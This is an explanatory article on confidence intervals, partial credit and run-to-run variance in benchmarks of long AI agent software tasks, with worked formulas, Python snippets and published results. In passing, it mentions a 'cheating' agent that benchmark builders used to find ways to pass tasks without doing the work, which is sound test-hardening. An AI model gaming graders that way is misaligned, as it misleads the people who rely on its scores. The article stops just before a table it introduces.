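# Confidence Intervals and Partial Credit in Benchmarks of Multi-Step Software Tasks

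## What a pass rate measures

An AI agent is a language model combined with a program, called a scaffold or harness, that gives the model tools such as a command line and controls when the model stops. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of tasks, each with an automatic grader. Software tasks in these benchmarks have become long, and an agent may have to rebuild a library or repair a data pipeline over several hours and hundreds of commands. Researchers usually report one number, the pass rate, the share of tasks the agent completed.

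A pass rate usually comes from a few dozen tasks, sometimes attempted only once each. A second attempt or a different choice of tasks would give a somewhat different result. Statistical methods can estimate how much the result would vary and whether the gap between two agents is bigger than luck alone would produce. Some benchmarks also give partial credit for unfinished tasks, which changes the scores and sometimes the ranking.

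### From instruction to verdict

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents 20 very long software tasks. In one, the agent must write a decoder in C for Zstandard, a file-compression format. It may work only from the format's public specification and may not use the existing open-source library.

The task is a folder in a standard layout called Harbor. According to Harbor's *Task Structure*, it contains a written instruction, a recipe for a container (a sealed-off software environment that starts the same way every time), a test script and, optionally, a reference solution. At the beginning of a run, the harness starts the container and gives the agent the instruction. The agent writes code, compiles it, runs it, reads the errors and edits again until it submits its work or reaches the time limit, which is two to ten hours in SWE-Marathon.

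The verdict depends only on the final state of the container, not on the steps that led to it. The harness runs the decoder on six public files and 37 hidden ones, which cover awkward cases such as checksums and files made of several compressed pieces. If all 43 outputs are correct, the run passes and the test script writes a 1 to a reward file. Otherwise it writes a 0. A run whose decoder handles 42 of the 43 files therefore scores 0, as does a run that produces no decoder.

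A run is one attempt by one agent at one task (Harbor calls it a trial), and a run that meets every requirement is a strict pass. The requirements can include leaving other things intact. For example, *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of tests for the new features and another for features that already worked, and a run must score 100% on both to pass.

Researchers calculate a pass rate by averaging the verdicts. When each task has several runs, they average within each task first and then across tasks, so that every task counts equally. Many papers call the result pass@1, meaning the agent's chance of success on a single attempt. Pass@1 can be calculated from several runs per task. Desai and colleagues, for example, report it from five runs per task, or 100 runs per agent.

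### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows most of the difficulties. It tested 17 models on 46 tasks that an agent carries out entirely from the command line. Each model attempted each task once, with a 90-minute limit, for a total of 782 runs. Sixteen models ran in the same harness, Terminus-2, and GPT-5.3 Codex ran in OpenAI's Codex.

The tasks cover nine categories, and only some of them are software engineering.

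| Category | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software and reverse engineering | 7 | Find and fix hidden bugs in a processor design |
| Multimodal and imaging analysis | 6 | Measure flooding from satellite images |
| Earth, climate and energy | 6 | Check groundwater simulations against an official solver |
| Scientific computing and simulation | 6 | Speed up a simulation of gravity among many bodies |
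| Systems, performance and security | 5 | Make a database answer queries faster |
| Research reproduction and machine learning | 5 | Reproduce a network experiment from a paper |
| Interactive games | 4 | Survive as long as possible against a chess engine |
| Professional workflows | 4 | Answer legal questions from about 600 documents |
| Logic puzzles | 3 | Solve a series of Sokoban puzzles |

Software tasks make up only 12 of the 46, even if the systems category is included. Many of the other tasks also involve repairing code, but a pass rate on this suite still measures performance on long command-line work in general.

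The grader does not return a bare 1 or 0. It divides each task into subtasks and gives subtask $k$ a score $r_k$ between 0 and 1. Some subtasks are yes-or-no checks, such as whether a service responds. Others measure how close a result is to the right value, or the share of game levels the agent completed. The task's score is the weighted average

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where the weights $w_k$ are equal by default, with extra weight on the final goal where the designers thought it necessary. Take a task with four equally weighted subtasks, three of them complete and one half done: R is 3.5/4, or 0.875. If the half-done subtask is the final goal and has three times the weight of the others, R falls to 4.5/6, or 0.75. Most of the weight goes to hidden checks that feed the agent's program harder inputs than the public examples, so a program that only fits the examples scores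 badly.

Li and colleagues convert R into a pass or a fail using a cut-off, and report results at 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0. Only R = 1.0 is a strict pass. Their headline figure uses 0.95, where the top scorer, xAI's Grok 4.5, passed 13 of 46 tasks (28.3%). In the same runs, it passed 9 (19.6%) at 1.0. The cut-off is also stricter for some tasks than for others. At 0.95, a model that misses one of ten equal yes-or-no subtasks fails with an R of 0.90, but a model that misses one of twenty passes with exactly 0.95.

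### Why the suites are small and uneven

Forty-six tasks is not unusually few. SWE-Marathon and LongCLI-Bench have 20 each, and the first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0, a community project from 2026, has 74. SWE-bench Verified, an older suite in which each task is a single fix to an existing code base, has 500.

Long tasks take a lot of work to write. Feng and colleagues collected 958 university assignments and 50 real workflows and kept 20 tasks. An expert needs more than 1,000 minutes on average to complete one, and someone had to complete each of them to prove it was solvable. Checking the tasks takes more work. For SWE-Marathon, reviewers read the logs of trial runs to see whether failures came from the agent or from a faulty task, while a "cheating" agent looked for ways to pass without doing the work. More than 100 contributors and reviewers worked on the 74 tasks in Terminal-Bench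 3.0.

The runs are also expensive. A run on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench cost $10.79 and took 89 minutes on average, or about $8,400 and 1,160 hours of agent time for all 782 runs. Five runs per task instead of one would have cost around $42,000. Other suites are more expensive. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) put the price of one pass through the 112 tasks of the LoopsBench suite at up to $11,354, and tested a sample of 28 tasks instead.

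The tasks within a suite are also very heterogeneous. They differ in subject, as the table shows, and in length. SWE-Marathon estimates that a human expert would need 40 hours for some of its tasks and 400 for others. The number of tests varies even more. One SWE-Marathon task has 12 tests and another has 68,186, but each counts as one task in the pass rate. Tasks also differ in difficulty. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the average R across models reached 0.5 on only eight of the 46 tasks.

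When tasks differ in difficulty, an agent's average pass rate may be far from its chance of success on any one of them. In an example from *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), an agent has a 20% chance of passing each task in three quarters of a benchmark and an 80% chance of passing each of the rest. Its expected pass rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%.

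### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Many well-known agent benchmarks report a pass rate without its uncertainty. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld among them, and attributes the omission partly to the expense of agent runs. This is understandable but unfortunate, because a pass rate is more uncertain when it is based on few tasks and few runs.

Grok 4.5's 28.3% is a point estimate, a single best guess at an underlying rate that nobody can observe directly. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, over repetitions of the experiment. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that, over many repetitions, captures the true value 95% of the time. The usual recipe, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for large sets of questions, takes the estimate plus or minus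 1.96 standard errors. For 13 passes out of 46 the standard error is about 6.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 15% to 41%. (With so few tasks there are better formulas, but they also give a wide range.)

The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval that contains the true pass rate. If 1,000 teams repeated the experiment and each computed its own interval, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true rate, and no team could tell from its own data whether its interval was one of them. A very common mistake is to read the result as a 95% chance that Grok 4.5's true pass rate lies between 15% and 41%. The true rate is a fixed number, so this particular interval either contains it or does not.

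A method's coverage is how often its confidence intervals contain the true value. If its assumptions fail, a nominal 95% method may have only 85% coverage, and its users will be too confident, with no sign of the problem in the results.

### These tasks, or tasks like them

These definitions all refer to repeating the experiment, which can be done in two ways. One is to run Grok 4.5 again on the same 46 tasks. The results would differ somewhat, because language models generate text partly at random and, as *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* points out, hardware and the test environment add further randomness. The other way is to write 46 new tasks of the same kind and run Grok 4.5 on those.

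The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named the two targets in February 2026. NIST's *New Report* defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the wider population of similar questions. A fixed-suite interval is an interval for benchmark accuracy and reflects only variation between runs. A new-task interval is an interval for generalized accuracy, and it is wider because it also accounts for chance in which tasks were included in the suite.

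Suppose an agent passes the same 13 tasks on every run and fails the same 33. Its pass rate on these 46 tasks is 28.3%, with no uncertainty. Further runs would not make its pass rate on other tasks any clearer, because they would repeat the same 46 tasks. In general, more runs shrink the uncertainty about an agent's pass rate on the tasks tested towards zero, but they can only partly reduce the uncertainty about its pass rate on other tasks.

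So two agents can differ clearly on a benchmark even when the same data don't show which would do better on similar tasks, and NIST notes that this may happen. A developer checking whether an update made an agent worse at a fixed set of jobs needs an interval for performance on those jobs alone. Someone choosing an agent for their own work needs an interval that covers similar tasks, and most claims that one agent is "better" are about similar tasks too. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks with five runs each, reports both intervals. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench cannot easily do so because it has only one run per task, and a single failure might come from an agent that never passes that task or from one that passes it four times in ten.

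A new-task interval assumes, as Miller does, that the questions in a test are random draws from a hypothetical, infinite population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls this population a "question universe" and says that, under this assumption, the original conclusions should generally hold on a new test with the same spread of difficulty.

Benchmark tasks are not drawn at random. People pick them, often with an eye to what current models cannot do. Feng and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex agent on their candidate assignments and discarded the ones it handled well, which were most of them. The best agent in their tests then passed 16.7% of the remaining tasks, a figure that does not carry over to the original pool. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench started with 120 candidates, kept 46, and adjusted the difficulty by repeatedly running one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro,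 which later appeared on the leaderboard with 3 passes out of 46. It is hard to say what population those 46 tasks represent, and the tuning may have put DeepSeek's model at some disadvantage.

The objection is right about the assumption, but the interval is still useful. Redrawing the tasks at random shows how much the score depends on which ones were included, which is how *AgentHPOBench* (2026) interprets its intervals. A ranking is fragile if swapping a few tasks for others from the same list could reverse it, regardless of how the list was compiled.

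For claims about agents in general, such an interval is best treated as a lower limit on the real uncertainty, although a simple formula can give too wide a range if it ignores that the designers carefully balanced the suite across subjects. The interval doesn't account for a biased choice of tasks, which more runs cannot correct, or for the choice of harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that adding tasks does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of harness. That choice can matter a good deal. In the SWE-Marathon tests, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run under Terminus 2 and 4.8 million under Codex. An interval from runs in one harness cannot show how the same model would have scored in the other.

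## Intervals for a single pass rate on few tasks

In the simplest case, an agent attempts each task once and every run either passes or fails. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench fits this description at any given cut-off. Grok 4.5's result at 0.95 then comes down to two numbers, 13 passes and 46 tasks, and an interval needs nothing else. (Partial scores need other formulas.)

Four common interval methods treat the 46 tasks as random draws from a wider population, of which the agent would pass a share θ. Every run then has the same chance θ of passing. The tasks can differ in difficulty, because each draw has the same chance of producing a hard one. If the draws are also independent, the number of passes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. Independence is doubtful when several tasks belong to one family.

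The resulting intervals are therefore new-task intervals. Data with several runs per task need a different calculation.

### Four formulas

The recipe of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is the normal approximation, also known as the Wald interval. With an observed pass rate $\hat p$ on $n$ tasks, it is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For Grok 4.5 this gives 15.2% to 41.3%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few tasks or when θ is close to 0 or 1. Another weakness is that the standard error depends on the unknown θ, and the formula uses $\hat p$ in its place.

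Wilson's interval avoids that substitution. It goes through every candidate value of θ, works out the standard error that this value would imply, and keeps the candidate if the observed pass rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two end points, with $z = 1.96$, gives

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\left(\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

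Grok 4.5's interval is now 17.3% to 42.5%. Its midpoint is 29.9%, slightly above the observed 28.3%, because the formula pulls the estimate towards one half. Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that this pull is about as strong as adding two imaginary passes and two imaginary failures. The Agresti-Coull interval is a shortcut that adds those four results and then applies the normal formula. Thirteen out of 46 becomes 15 out of 50, which gives an interval of 17.3% to 42.7%, almost the same as Wilson's.

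The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit is 16.0%, the value of θ at which an agent would pass 13 or more of the 46 tasks 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is 43.5%, the value at which an agent would pass 13 or fewer 2.5% of the time. This guarantees at least 95% coverage for any θ. Because passes come in whole numbers, the coverage is usually higher than 95%, and the interval is wider than it needs to be.

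The fourth method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing what one believes about θ before seeing any results, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the updated distribution (the posterior) is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures. For Grok 4.5, the posterior is Beta(14, 34), and its middle 95% runs from 17.3% to 42.6%.

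Statisticians call this a credible interval. Given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true pass rate lies between 17.3% and 42.6%. People often make the same claim about confidence intervals, but there it is wrong. A credible interval depends on the prior. Under a uniform prior, a 90% pass rate is as plausible as a 10% one, which is hard to believe of a suite tuned to be difficult. With 46 results the prior matters little, since it carries about as much weight as one extra pass and one extra failure.

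The table adds two other results: a single pass, which was the score of four models at the 0.95 cut-off, and none at all.

| Method | 13 of 46 | 1 of 46 | 0 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15.2% to 41.3% | −2.0% to 6.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 17.3% to 42.5% | 0.4% to 11.3% | 0% to 7.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 16.0% to 43.5% | 0.1% to 11.5% | 0% to 7.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 17.3% to 42.6% | 0.5% to 11.3% | 0.1% to 7.5% |

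The SciPy library for Python computes the last three directly:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta
r = binomtest(13, 46)
r.proportion_ci(method="wilson")
r.proportion_ci(method="exact")   # Clopper-Pearson
beta(14, 34).interval(0.95)       # Bayesian
```

### When nearly every run fails

For Grok 4.5, the choice of method moves each end of the interval by about two points, but it matters far more for the weaker models. Li and colleagues report that ten of the 17 models passed no task at the strict cut-off of 1.0. With $\hat p = 0$, the normal formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that an agent that failed all 46 tasks could never pass a task of this kind.

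An agent that fails all 46 tasks may still have a true pass rate above zero. One with a true pass rate of 5%, for example, would fail all of them about 9% of the time. At a true rate of 7.7%, the chance falls to 2.5%, which makes 7.7% the upper limit of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. Wilson's formula gives the same limit to one decimal place. The ten models all scored zero, so they share an interval from 0% to 7.7%, and their true pass rates could differ within that range.

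(The Bayesian interval in the table starts just above zero because it cuts 2.5% off each end of the posterior, even when the most plausible value is zero itself. An interval that keeps the most plausible values instead, known as a highest-density interval, runs from 0% to 6.2%.)

The normal formula also fails when an agent has only a few passes. On 46 tasks, its lower limit is negative with one, two or three passes. At the 0.95 cut-off, 12 of the 17 models have one to three passes and two have none, so the formula gives a sensible-looking interval for only three models.

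Cutting off the negative part of the normal interval does not improve its coverage. An agent with a true pass rate of 2% has a 39% chance of passing none of 46 tasks. When that happens, the normal interval is a single point at zero and misses the true rate, so its coverage for this agent is only about 60%. For the same agent, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain the true rate about 94% of the time, and the Clopper-Pearson interval about 99%.

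### More tasks, narrower intervals

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many tasks. The table shows Wilson intervals for an agent that passes about 30% of its tasks, and the upper limit for an agent that passes none.

| Tasks | Passed | Wilson interval | Width | Upper limit after zero passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
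| 20 | 6 | 14.5% to 51.9% | 37 points | 16.1% |
| 46 | 14 | 19.1% to 44.8% | 26 points | 7.7% |
| 100 | 30 | 21.9% to 39.6% | 18 points | 3.7% |
| 500 | 150 | 26.1% to 34.2% | 8 points | 0.8% |

With 20 tasks, the size of SWE-Marathon and LongCLI-Bench, one run per task can hardly distinguish an agent that passes one task in six from one that passes half. Even 500 tasks leave a margin of about four percentage points on either side. When an agent passes no tasks, the upper limit on its pass rate shrinks faster than this margin as tasks are added, roughly in inverse proportion to their number, so results from a suite that no agent can solve still limit the pass rate fairly precisely.

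Anglin used the Agresti-Coull interval to calculate how many results a given precision requires. For a true rate of 30% (or 70%, since the formula is symmetric), a margin of ten points requires 78 results, five points requires 320, and two and a half points requires 1,288. Rates closer to 0% or 100% require fewer results. At 10%, 145 are enough for a margin of five points.

Few developers of long tasks could build 320 of them, so most will have to accept wide intervals. That makes it more important that the intervals do not understate the uncertainty.

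### Testing the methods by simulation

In a simulation, the experimenter sets the true pass rate and can count how often each method's interval contains it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 sets. They computed the intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.

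The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every set size. Clopper-Pearson intervals covered the true rate more often than stated, as the theory predicts. The normal intervals covered it much less often than stated on small sets, but approached the stated level as the sets grew. They were also inefficient, because raising their stated level until they covered the true rate 95% of the time would make them wider than the Wilson intervals.

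This set-up favored the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution it uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true rates clustered around 17%, 50% and 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on very small sets, but this mostly went away with more data.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives exact coverage figures for sample sizes closer to those of agent suites. Its simulation used 12 true rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of rate and sample size. All intervals had a stated confidence level of 95%.

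| Method | 15 tasks | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Plain bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| Bayesian | 96.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.7% |

On about 50 tasks, a normal interval designed to miss the true rate one time in 20 missed it one time in eight. Seven of the 12 true rates were within ten points of 0% or 100%, where the normal formula does worst. When Arawjo instead drew small samples from real benchmark results, the normal interval had better coverage, 84.9% on 15 questions and 94.9% on 100. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench looks more like the first test, since most of its pass rates are below 7%.

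Across all combinations of true rate and suite size, the lowest coverage was 90.8% for Wilson's interval and 81.0% for the Bayesian one. Clopper-Pearson's coverage never fell below 95.0%, but its interval was about 10% wider than Wilson's on average. It is a reasonable choice when missing the true rate would have serious consequences, for example when a developer has to show that a pass rate is below some limit.

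The plain bootstrap did no better than the normal formula. To bootstrap Grok 4.5's score, a computer draws 46 results at random from the 46 observed ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the pass rate. It does this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the rates. This interval is 15.2% to 41.3%, the same as the normal one. When an agent has passed nothing, every redraw consists of 46 failures, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width. Anglin found that adding one artificial pass and one artificial failure before redrawing largely fixes the problem. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals altogether for fewer than 100 tasks.

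### Is the central limit theorem good enough?

Miller recommends computing standard errors from the central limit theorem and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. Bowyer and colleagues tell researchers not to use the theorem when they have fewer than a few hundred results. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Miller's advice applies to evaluations with "a large number of questions", though he gives no threshold, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal-approximation formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

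Between those sizes, the gap between the normal and Wilson intervals depends largely on the pass rate. One of Miller's fictional examples is a model that scores 83.6% on a coding test of 164 questions. For 137 correct answers out of 164, the normal interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and Wilson's is 77.1% to 88.4%, a difference too small to affect any sensible decision. But for an agent that passes five of 500 tasks, the normal interval is 0.1% to 1.9% and Wilson's is 0.4% to 2.3%. These intervals differ noticeably, even though the suite is large, because there are so few passes.

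Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) concluded in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that common textbook rules for when the normal formula is safe, such as at least five passes and five failures, cannot be trusted. The formula's coverage varies erratically and can get worse when the sample grows slightly. For small samples, they recommended Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior. For larger samples, they recommended the Agresti-Coull interval.

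The dispute therefore matters for suites of a few dozen tasks and for pass rates near 0% or 100%, and most long-task benchmarks have both. In these cases the evidence favours Bowyer and colleagues. The normal formula's one lasting advantage is that it extends easily to groups of related tasks and to differences between agents, which is irrelevant for a single pass rate. Wilson's interval is the better default for a single pass rate. It takes one line of code and gives practically the same answer as the normal formula wherever the normal formula works.

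Published charts can mislead even when the formula is sound. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), Arawjo points out that AI companies often draw error bars one standard error either side of the estimate, and often don't label them. Such bars have only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value. For Grok 4.5, the bar would run from 21.6% to 34.9%, about half the width of any of the 95% intervals.

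## Repeated runs and tasks of unequal difficulty

The formulas for a single pass rate need only two numbers because each task has one result. When an agent attempts each task several times, it passes some tasks on every run, some on none, and others on only some runs. These patterns show how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and how much from random variation between runs.

### Splitting the variance

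Suppose an agent has a fixed but unknown chance $p_i$ of passing task $i$. The choice of tasks and the luck of each run then both affect the observed pass rate. Statisticians measure the two effects as variances (squared standard deviations), because the variances of independent effects add.

One run of task $i$ has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)$. This is zero if the agent always or never passes the task, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the agent passes half the time. Averaging $K$ independent runs divides it by $K$. The tasks themselves add $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, the variance of $p_i$ from one task to another. Averaging over $n$ tasks divides the total by $n$, which gives the decomposition that Miller recommends:

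$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the observed pass rate and $\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]$ is the within-task variance, averaged over tasks. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error for a new-task interval. A fixed-suite interval keeps the tasks as they are, so $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ drops out and only the within-task part remains. (The formula treats tasks as independent draws, which is wrong when they come in families.)

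Extra runs reduce only the within-task part of the variance. In Miller's example, $p_i$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is 1/12 and the average within-task variance is 1/6. Two runs per task cut the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The table shows this example for a suite of 46 tasks, with 95% margins in percentage points.

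| Runs per task | Total variance, relative to one run | New-task margin | Fixed-suite margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | ±14.4 | ±11.8 |
| 2 | 67% | ±11.8 | ±8.3 |
| 4 | 50% | ±10.2 | ±5.9 |
| 6 | 44% | ±9.6 | ±4.8 |
| No limit | 33% | ±8.3 | 0 |

Four runs on each of 46 tasks make 184 runs. Running 184 different tasks once each would give a new-task margin of ±7.2 points instead of ±10.2. Adding tasks is therefore better than repeating them for anyone interested in similar tasks, as long as runs are the main expense. For long tasks they often aren't, since an expert may need days to write and check each task.

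### Two agents with the same pass rate

Two imaginary agents each have a 50% pass rate on 46 tasks. The erratic agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, while the consistent agent always passes the same 23 tasks and always fails the rest. If each task is run once, the consistent agent passes exactly 23 and the erratic agent passes about 23, so it is hard to tell which is which.

| | Erratic agent | Consistent agent |
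|---|---|---|
| Variance between tasks | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average within-task variance | 0.25 | 0 |
| New-task margin, one run per task | ±14.4 | ±14.4 |
| Fixed-suite margin, one run per task | ±14.4 | 0 |
| New-task margin, five runs per task | ±6.5 | ±14.4 |
| Fixed-suite margin, five runs per task | ±6.5 | 0 |

With one run per task, the new-task margins are equal because the two variances always add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the agent's overall pass rate. The binomial formulas could therefore ignore differences in task difficulty. More runs per task narrow only the erratic agent's interval.

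Some real agents come close to the consistent one. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It passed 42 tasks every time, six never, and the other two in four of five runs. These counts give a fixed-suite margin of about ±1 point and a new-task margin of about ±9. A weaker agent may be much less consistent. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a coding benchmark five times with GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because it was likely to be unstable. Of 32 test cases, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

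### Calculating both intervals

Both standard errors are easy to calculate from a table of results with one row per task and one column per run. Let $\hat p_i$ be the share of runs that passed task $i$. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{new}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(\hat p_i-\bar p)^2}{n(n-1)}},\qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{K-1}}$$

```python
import numpy as np
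# x: an array of 0s and 1s, one row per task, one column per run
n, K = x.shape
p = x.mean(axis=1)
se_new = p.std(ddof=1) / np.sqrt(n)
se_fixed = np.sqrt((p * (1 - p) / (K - 1)).sum()) / n
```

The new-task formula needs no separate term for run variation, because random differences between runs already add to the spread of the $\hat p_i$. The fixed-suite formula divides by $K-1$, so it is undefined when each task is run only once, as in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench.

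An agent can have a fixed-suite standard error of zero without being perfectly consistent. If it passes a task five times out of five, its true chance of passing may still be as low as 48%, by the Clopper-Pearson formula.

A common mistake is to pool all runs as if each came from a different task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* shows this with simulated data from 20 tasks, each run 20 times. The pass rate was 48.3% either way. Pooling all 400 runs gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure for new tasks was 7.3 points, almost three times as large. For the fixed suite, where only variation between runs matters, the standard error was 2.0 points, so the pooled figure was too high. Adding runs makes the mistake worse for new tasks, because the pooled standard error shrinks towards zero while the number of tasks stays at 20.

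### Sixty thousand runs on SWE-bench Verified

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the most thorough measurement of run variation in coding agents. The study covered Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next token, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. Each combination ran ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs.

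For each of the 12 combinations, the best and worst pass rates from ten runs of the suite differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% under identical settings. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. A developer who ran the suite once before a change and once after it could easily see a gain of two or three points when nothing had improved.

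Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the standard deviation. Rounding in parallel calculations and the way a server groups requests can still change which token has the highest probability, and one different token can change the rest of the run. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next step slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

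Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the benchmark measures. DeepSWE-preview's pass rate in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, although Devstral-2's barely changed. Miller had already advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies uniformly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run is unchanged, and averaging more runs can no longer reduce it.

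Bjarnason and colleagues also worked out how many passes through the suite a developer needs to detect a real improvement. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation between passes and $\Delta$ as the size of the improvement, each agent needs

$$2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

passes for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a gain of two points takes about nine passes per agent and a gain of one point takes 36. On 500 tasks, 36 passes amount to 18,000 runs for each agent.

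These figures cover only run variation on the same 500 tasks. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass rate of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Averaging ten passes brings its fixed-suite margin down to about ±0.9 points, but by Miller's decomposition its new-task margin is still about ±3.1. Nine passes may therefore establish a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified without establishing one on similar tasks. (Comparing two agents task by task removes some of the task variation.)

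All three models were open-weight (anyone can download them) and below the frontier. The best combination passed about 64% of the tasks. The figures may not apply to stronger agents, because variation between runs depends on how many tasks an agent passes only some of the time. A frontier agent's score will vary little on a suite whose tasks it nearly always passes, but may vary a lot on a harder suite.

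Longer tasks might vary more, as Bjarnason and colleagues expect, since an early difference has more time to grow. The evidence on this is thin and mixed. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *PhysDesignBench*, ran Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 three times on 26 engineering tasks, many of which took it over an hour. Its average score of 31.6 out of 100 had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points between runs, although some individual tasks varied considerably. Three runs of one agent, scored with partial credit, cannot settle the matter. (*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) took the opposite approach and repeated a single task 52 times per pairing.)

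### What published intervals cover

Benchmarks report margins that look alike but cover different sources of chance.

In *BC-Bench*, Sun and Hansen (2026) tested agents on 101 bug fixes in AL, the programming language of a Microsoft business-software product. They ran the suite five times and bootstrapped the five pass rates. Claude Opus 4.6 in GitHub Copilot scored 65.1%, with an interval of 62.6% to 67.6%. They state that the interval reflects variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks, so it is a fixed-suite interval.

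Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, had three attempts at each of 60 software-engineering tasks, but the public leaderboard gives only each model's pass rate. They therefore calculated the narrowest and widest new-task margins that a pass rate could have. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two attempts at the same task. The margin is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{60}\cdot\frac{1+2\rho}{3}}$$

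At a 50% pass rate, the margin is ±7.3 points if all tasks are equally hard ($\rho = 0$), as for the erratic agent, and ±12.7 points if every task is all-or-nothing ($\rho = 1$), as for the consistent agent. The second margin is wider because three attempts at an all-or-nothing task give no more information than one. This method works for any benchmark that publishes only averages, with $K$ in place of 3 and $K-1$ in place of 2.

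*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach to its 284 tasks, each attempted three times. It applies Wilson's formula to all the attempts as if they were independent, which is the pooling mistake. It reports a score of 43.5% ± 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 in Codex.

BC-Bench and SWE Atlas also report how many tasks an agent passed on every attempt. These counts are enough to put rough limits on both kinds of margin without the results for each task. The table shows these limits next to the published figures.

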